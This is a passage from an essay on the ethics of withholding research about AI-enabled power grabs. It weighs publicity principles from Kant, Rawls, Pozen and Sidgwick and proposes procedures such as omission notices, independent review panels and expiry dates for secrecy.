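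Both the benefits and the misuse of a published paper depend on uncertain steps. For misuse to occur, someone with the means to seize power has to read the paper, learn something new from it, decide to act, and succeed where they would otherwise have failed. People who favour secrecy can overlook this when they picture a particular plotter reading a particular paragraph, yet dismiss the benefits of publication because they can't name the official who would fix the problem.

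Anyone who makes either mistake will treat the two invented documents alike, and so isn't weighing costs against harms at all. Someone who counts misuse as zero because it is speculative will publish both the general account and the detailed operational plan, while someone who counts the benefits as zero will withhold both, along with anything else that carries the slightest risk.

Estimating benefit and harm as ranges is more honest than giving each a single number. Suppose the benefit of publishing the plan is between 10 and 50 units and the added harm is between 60 and 800. Even the lowest harm exceeds the highest benefit, so the author should withhold the plan. For the general account, the benefit might be between 25 and 100 units and the harm between 2 and 60. Publishing it still looks better, but the ranges overlap, so the author could be wrong.

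The author can narrow that overlap by searching the literature, a step Millidge found people skipping. If the idea has been in print for decades, the estimate of harm falls towards 2, and if it is new, the author has more reason to hesitate.

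## When withholding is legitimate, and which procedures would make it so

An author can correctly estimate the harms and benefits of publication and still lack the right to decide for everyone else. Suppose two authors remove the same dangerous paragraph. One follows a published rule, tells readers that something is missing and lets an outsider check the decision, while the other does none of these things. Both prevent the same misuse, but only the first gives readers much reason to accept the decision.

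### Kant, Rawls and the publicity condition

The publicity condition goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle behind an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), this test can show that a principle is unjust but not that it is just. The test applies to the principle, not to each action. Police who keep the date of a raid on the mafia secret can still pass it, because they can announce that they carry out surprise raids.

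Kant reasoned that if everyone would oppose a principle once they knew it, they must oppose it because it threatens them with injustice. But people also oppose things for bad reasons, so the legal philosopher David Luban suggested a narrower test. If publicity would defeat a principle, that counts against the principle only if whatever defeats it is at least partly justifiable. A plotter has no justification for exploiting a published weakness, so the fact that publication would help the plotter is no objection to withholding. Citizens would be justified in their anger if they learned that researchers hide a company's failings at its request, so that anger does count against the practice.

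One problem with Kant's publicity test, which rejects principles that would defeat their own purpose if made public, is that more principles pass it as a ruler grows stronger. Kant thought a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, since nobody could stop him. Someone who had already entrenched their power with AI could probably publish all of their principles.

The other problem is how generally to state the principle. "We will raid the warehouse on Tuesday" fails, while "officials may do whatever serves the public good" passes but permits almost anything. A research group that announced "we withhold what is dangerous" would tell the public very little. A useful rule must be specific enough for an outsider to name a finding the group would have to publish.

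John Rawls made publicity a requirement for principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), meaning that people choosing principles for their society have to assume everyone will know them. He later argued that citizens should justify political power only with reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics doubt that many such reasons exist, because people disagree about political values too.

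Rawls's idea still helps in choosing how to defend a secrecy rule. The argument "AI will outthink every general by 2030, so we must keep quiet" will convince only people who share the forecast, but a sceptic about AI could also accept "Somebody could exploit this weakness before anyone fixes it."

### Secret policies, public rules

Some government policies work only if they are secret, but citizens can't approve a policy they can't see. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson proposed that a democracy may keep a policy secret if it decides publicly to allow that kind of secrecy. For example, voters can debate the use of undercover police without learning any officer's name. Thompson calls this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy.

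People can't always tell from a public decision of this kind what will be kept secret. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) discusses the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Everyone knew that the government was keeping military secrets, and most people presumably approved, but hardly anyone could have guessed that those secrets included experiments on people.

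Pozen therefore treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. The second factor is the least obvious. Suppose only the leaders of the CIA know of a plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law and they may well object. Telling the same number of extra CIA officers would probably change much less. Likewise, a researcher who has shown a memo to ten colleagues in AI safety could make it a much shallower secret by showing it to one constitutional lawyer.

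Pozen thinks deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. People who don't know that a secret exists can't offer information that would improve the decision. Most of the benefits of secrecy also don't require hiding the secret's existence. The public knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and those discussions still seem to work well enough. Deep secrets may also be more likely to come out dramatically, since an unhappy insider has few people to complain to. For example, a Justice Department lawyer exposed a secret surveillance programme under George W. Bush by telephoning the *New York Times*.

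Some secrets, such as the assassination plot, do have to be deep to work. Pozen also imagines a health agency that, to avoid a panic, says nothing about a new virus while it finds out how dangerous it is. The agency knows more than anyone about viruses, but it has no special expertise in deciding whether avoiding a panic matters more than letting people take precautions, and by keeping quiet it makes that decision alone.

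For research on power grabs, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Withholding a finding about power grabs affects people who have no part in the decision.
2. The decision has legitimacy only if those people have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it.
3. They can't judge the decision on its merits, because they would have to see the finding.
4. They can still have good reason to accept it if they know the rule behind it, can criticise that rule, and can tell whether people follow it.
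5. Otherwise they have only the researcher's word, which someone hiding a friend's misconduct would give just as readily.
6. So withholding is legitimate only if the rule is public and open to criticism, and outsiders can tell whether people follow it.

The fifth premise is a little too strong. A researcher with a long record of good decisions has earned some trust, but outsiders can know this only if they have seen some of those decisions. The conclusion also gives only a necessary condition. A group could announce that it withholds anything embarrassing to its donors, follow that rule faithfully, and still be wrong to do so.

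Necessity alone doesn't make secrecy legitimate either. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska 2022) examines officials' habit of defending secrecy as necessary to protect the state's basic interests. Even if secrecy is the only way to achieve a goal, people can still reasonably ask who chose that goal.

### Sidgwick's case for keeping the rule secret too

Henry Sidgwick rejected the publicity condition in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He was a utilitarian, meaning he believed the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and he thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right.

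Sidgwick compared celibacy with lying. Either would be disastrous if everyone practised it. Society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, because most people will want to marry anyway. But if society announced that lying is sometimes permissible, people would feel less strongly that lying is wrong, and would do more of it. A justified lie may therefore be right only if nobody hears that it was justified. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. (He put it in a published book, though admittedly a long one.)

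Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended this "esoteric morality" in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). If an act's results determine whether it is right, and openness would change those results, the same act can be right in secret and wrong in public. They explain people's discomfort with this by arguing that it is usually good for people to condemn secret rule-breaking, so the disapproval is useful even in the rare case where the act was right.

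An organisation that studies power grabs could reason the same way. If it publicly allowed researchers to hide whole studies, people with poor judgement would hide too many. So it might promise the public that it hides no studies, and then hide one.

Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, those in power act on one set of principles and teach everyone else another. Williams objected to the kind of society this requires, in which an elite has to keep everyone else ignorant of how it makes decisions. He also doubted that a person could sincerely value honesty in daily life while seeing it, when theorising, as a useful habit for other people.

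A defender of secrecy can reply that a single secret act doesn't require a colonial administration, and that Williams hasn't shown that such an act must have bad results. This reply works for one act by one person, but it is much less convincing when an organisation acts secretly again and again and has to protect the practice with false statements.

Luban's more practical objection is that leaders aren't necessarily wise just because leaders and wise people are both few. A researcher gains the power to hide a study by being hired, probably without anyone first testing their judgement about secrecy.

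The calculation can also get the expected harm wrong by underestimating the chance of exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding a study prevents 50 units of harm, but that the loss of trust would cause 500 if the public found out. Hiding the study is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If a dozen people know, and each has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%.

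Esoteric morality is an especially awkward doctrine for this field, because researchers who accept it for themselves would struggle to explain why a chief executive shouldn't act on it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer may still be right about some individual acts. Someone who stumbles on an immediately usable way to seize power and never tells anyone has probably done the right thing, even though nobody else had a chance to accept the decision. A field can't make that its policy, because too many people would think their own case was the exception.

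### Researchers without public office

Thompson and Pozen wrote about governments, which tax people, can imprison them and act in their name. Private researchers do none of these things, and nobody has a right to read their notebooks. This suggests researchers owe the public less explanation than officials do.

But researchers also have less authority to keep secrets. Voters can choose a government that promises to protect certain kinds of information, and courts and legislators can check how it does so, but nobody has authorised a think tank to decide what the public may learn about coups. Pozen traces the distinction between deep and shallow secrets to the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who introduced it in 1988 for disputes between private parties, such as the two sides of a contract, rather than for government secrecy. She thought deep secrets were presumptively unjust in private disputes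 too, because people can't protect themselves against a secret they have no reason to suspect.

Researchers' obligations to the public should probably depend on how they use a finding. They owe very little if they have a dangerous idea and drop it. But if they use a withheld finding to lobby for a law, advise a company or steer grants, they are influencing other people, who can reasonably expect the publicity condition to apply. That expectation is stronger if the same few organisations hold most of the expertise, because the public then has few other experts to consult.

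### Six procedures

No single procedure deals with all the costs of secrecy.

| Procedure | What it helps with most | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Arbitrary decisions, chilling effects | Outsiders can't see how anyone applied them |
| Notice of an omission, with a reason | Deep secrecy, misleadingly complete accounts | Errors in the missing part, some suspicion |
| Conclusions and kinds of reasoning, without details | Undue trust, wasted work by newcomers | Errors in the details |
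| Independent reviewers with full access | Errors, conflicts of interest | The public has to trust the reviewers |
| Appeal | Excessive caution | No help to people who don't know about the decision |
| Expiry date | Permanent silence | Every cost until the date arrives |

Criteria for withholding should also cover what researchers must publish. A group might decide to withhold a specific weakness that somebody could exploit now, but always to publish historical cases and general arguments. It should also rule out some reasons for withholding, such as the chance that a funder would be annoyed.

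Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, wrote a questionnaire for AI laboratories that could be a starting point. It asks researchers to imagine that releasing their work led to a catastrophe, and to describe what might have happened. A version for research on power grabs should also ask them to imagine that withholding the work led to a catastrophe.

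A short notice of an omission could state what kind of material is missing, the criterion for withholding it, who made the decision and when the decision will be reviewed. Readers would then know that the published account is incomplete, and critics could ask precise questions about the omission, although the redaction experiments suggest that giving a reason won't remove all suspicion.

For whole documents, Pozen mentions Sweden, where government departments list their documents in an official register. Officials can still withhold a document, but people can find out that it exists. A handful of research organisations could keep a similar list, perhaps with only a date and a broad subject for each entry.

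Researchers can often disclose a conclusion, and the kind of reasoning behind it, without revealing the dangerous part. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI-enabled power grab in a certain country at 5% over the next decade, partly because of a weakness they won't describe. They could add that their estimate would be 3% without it, and publish all the reasoning behind the 3%. Critics could then challenge most of the argument, and readers would know how much the estimate depended on the secret. If two researchers rely on the same private memo, they should disclose that, so readers don't treat it as two separate pieces of evidence.

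Independent reviewers need to see everything and have no stake in the result. As in commercial arbitration, the author could pick one reviewer, a critic could pick another, and those two could pick a third. Sceptics would have more reason to trust this panel because a critic helped to choose it.

Adding a few reviewers doesn't make a leak much more likely. If five reviewers each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the chance of a leak is about 2.5%. Wasil and colleagues apply the same 99.5% figure to a group of 100 people and put the chance of a leak at 60%. The correct figure is 39%, because 61% is the chance that nobody leaks. Readers can catch this small error only because the arithmetic was published.

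The reviewers' discussions can stay private. Kogelmann (2021) argues in *Secret Government* that legislators should deliberate in private, but only with outside accountability and a careful choice of participants. To meet similar conditions, a review panel could publish its members' names, their links to the organisations involved, the vote and any dissent it can safely describe.

Appeals would let an author challenge an employer's veto, or let an outsider challenge an omission they learned about from a notice. Appeals don't work for deep secrets, which outsiders don't know exist, and Pozen notes that freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits have the same limit. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a laboratory's review board could decide whether to exempt a team from the usual delay. This is quick, but may mean asking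 the same people twice.

When secrecy has an expiry date, the paper is published on that date unless someone gives a new reason to withhold it. If the paper describes a weakness in an institution, the secrecy could expire after two years, or sooner if officials fix the weakness or someone else publishes it. Some weaknesses won't be fixed in two years, and the author could then renew the secrecy, but only after another review.

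### Three working or attempted models

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

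The redaction rule legally requires notice of omissions and makes it riskier to give a false reason for secrecy. A company that cites public safety when it is protecting a trade secret has to put that reason in writing, and the original will still exist if investigators look for it. But the rule doesn't require independent review of the original, an appeals process or an expiry date for redactions, and a vague justification might satisfy it. The law applies to AI developers, so researchers who study power grabs would have to adopt something similar voluntarily.

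Research on mirror bacteria offers a model of private preparation followed by full publication. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in normal life. Nobody has made them, but they might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. A group of scientists studied the danger privately, then in December 2024 published a 38-author article in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

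Specialists in several fields wrote the warning together with people who had worked towards making mirror cells. It was more credible because some of them were arguing against their own research plans. Since it was published, other scientists have been able to dispute the danger and how far any restrictions should go.

The circumstances unusually favoured publication. According to "Confronting risks of mirror life", mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would take great skill and money to make, so defenders had plenty of time to prepare. Almost nobody stands to gain from releasing them. A power grab could come sooner, and whoever carried it out would expect to benefit. This success is also visible because the warning was public, and nobody can count the private warnings that never came out.

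Wasil and colleagues proposed a more formal system for AI laboratories. A board with members from the technical safety, governance and security teams would review important releases and could recommend full publication, partial publication or no publication. Each laboratory would decide whether the board's recommendations were binding. Members would normally be employees but could consult outsiders. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that a member might fear retaliation for opposing a release the leadership wanted.

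Their other proposal deals with scientists' wish for credit. A team that makes a risky discovery writes it up, stores it in an encrypted repository with a time stamp, and adds a "security statement" explaining why it isn't publishing. If another team publishes something similar, the first team releases its paper and can prove that it made the discovery first. It may also publish once a set period has passed. Robert Hooke used a similar method in the 17th century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could claim priority later.

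The repository would preserve a record of what people withheld and why, which informal secrecy rarely does. But the security statement stays hidden along with the paper, so outsiders don't learn at the time that anything is missing. Somebody also has to decide when two papers are similar enough to trigger release, which is probably harder for political arguments than for algorithms. A repository for power-grab research would work better if the organisation running it published the number of papers it held each year.

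### Three invented cases

In the first case, a researcher publishes a paper on military procurement with one paragraph removed. A note explains that the paragraph described a weakness somebody could exploit now, that this meets a published criterion for withholding, and that an outside lawyer read the paragraph and agreed. The researcher will review the decision in 18 months. The lawyer may have missed a mistake in the paragraph, but this case comfortably passes the publicity condition because readers know the paragraph exists and can object to the criterion.

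In the second case, an organisation completes a study and hides its existence. This doesn't automatically fail the test. Government agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which US lawyers call a Glomar response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason why a rule permitting this couldn't be public. The organisation could likewise announce that it may hide an entire study in extreme cases.

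But outsiders couldn't tell whether the organisation was following such a rule or abusing it. Pozen finds it less objectionable to hide a policy's existence if officials have clear authority, face a crisis, pursue narrow and uncontroversial aims, would do severe harm by disclosing the policy, and disclose it as soon as possible afterwards. A research organisation rarely has clear authority over anything except its own staff. It should at least have independent reviewers read the study, set an expiry date for the secrecy, and publish a yearly count of hidden studies. Hiding a study isn't legitimate if the organisation does none of these or tells people that it has no hidden studies.

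In the third case, an author finds that senior executives at an AI company could secretly change a model's instructions. A reviewer who works for the company advises the author to withhold the finding, and the author agrees. Stated openly, the principle would be "we withhold findings about a company when its employees advise us to". Readers would object with good reason, so the principle fails Luban's version of Kant's test.

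A company employee who reviews a draft and recommends withholding details of a weakness may be right, because they might be the only person who knows that the weakness is real and that a fix is three weeks away. The author can use that knowledge without letting the employee decide whether to publish. The author could ask the company to check the facts, give it 90 days to fix the problem, and then publish unless a reviewer with no ties to the company recommends a further delay. This rule could be announced in advance and applied to every company. The finished paper should also mention that the company saw a draft.

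### Whether a notice gives the secret away

Announcing an omission can draw attention to it. If only 2 papers in 100 carry a notice that something was withheld, someone looking for dangerous material knows where to start. A detailed notice could reveal the omitted finding, particularly if the paper is about one small institution.

Withholding material without saying so can still draw attention to it. In the 1970s, Soviet analysts couldn't make sense of the official economic case for the American Space Shuttle. They suspected a hidden military purpose, and the Soviet Union built its own shuttle. Likewise, a careful reader may notice that a paper on military AI covers every stage of procurement except one, and suspect that the missing stage was withheld.

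Authors can make notices of withheld material less conspicuous by using them routinely. Suppose every paper ends with a statement about omissions, and 40 in 100 report one, 2 of them because the material could help a plotter and the rest mostly to protect interviewees or because some work is unfinished. If the statements don't give the reason, a plotter has to investigate 40 papers instead of 2. Honest readers also learn less, so authors should give the specific reason whenever that is safe. In the few cases where even a vague statement would reveal the secret, the author could tell only the reviewers at first and publish the notice later.

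### Whether a tiny field can staff a review board

The field has perhaps a dozen full-time researchers, too few to support a permanent committee, but there may not be much to review. Wasil and colleagues imagined five volunteers at each laboratory, who would clear most papers after reading the abstract. They expected only 3 to 10 decisions, apparently per year, to need a full review, even though those laboratories are much larger than this whole field.

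Suppose the field produces 30 papers a year and 3 of them need a full review. If three reviewers each spend two days per paper, the reviews take 18 working days a year. A dozen full-time researchers together work about 2,600 days a year, so reviewing would take less than 1% of their time even if they did all of it themselves.

Researchers who study AI-enabled power grabs shouldn't review all the decisions to withhold work themselves, because in such a small field independent reviewers are harder to find than time for reviewing. Retired judges, former officials and scholars of coups would make better reviewers, and they could serve on a panel shared with biosecurity or another field that faces similar decisions. A funder could pay for the panel but shouldn't choose its members. Until such a panel exists, a researcher working alone can still publish their criteria for withholding, tell readers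 what kind of material is missing, and set a date for reconsidering the decision.
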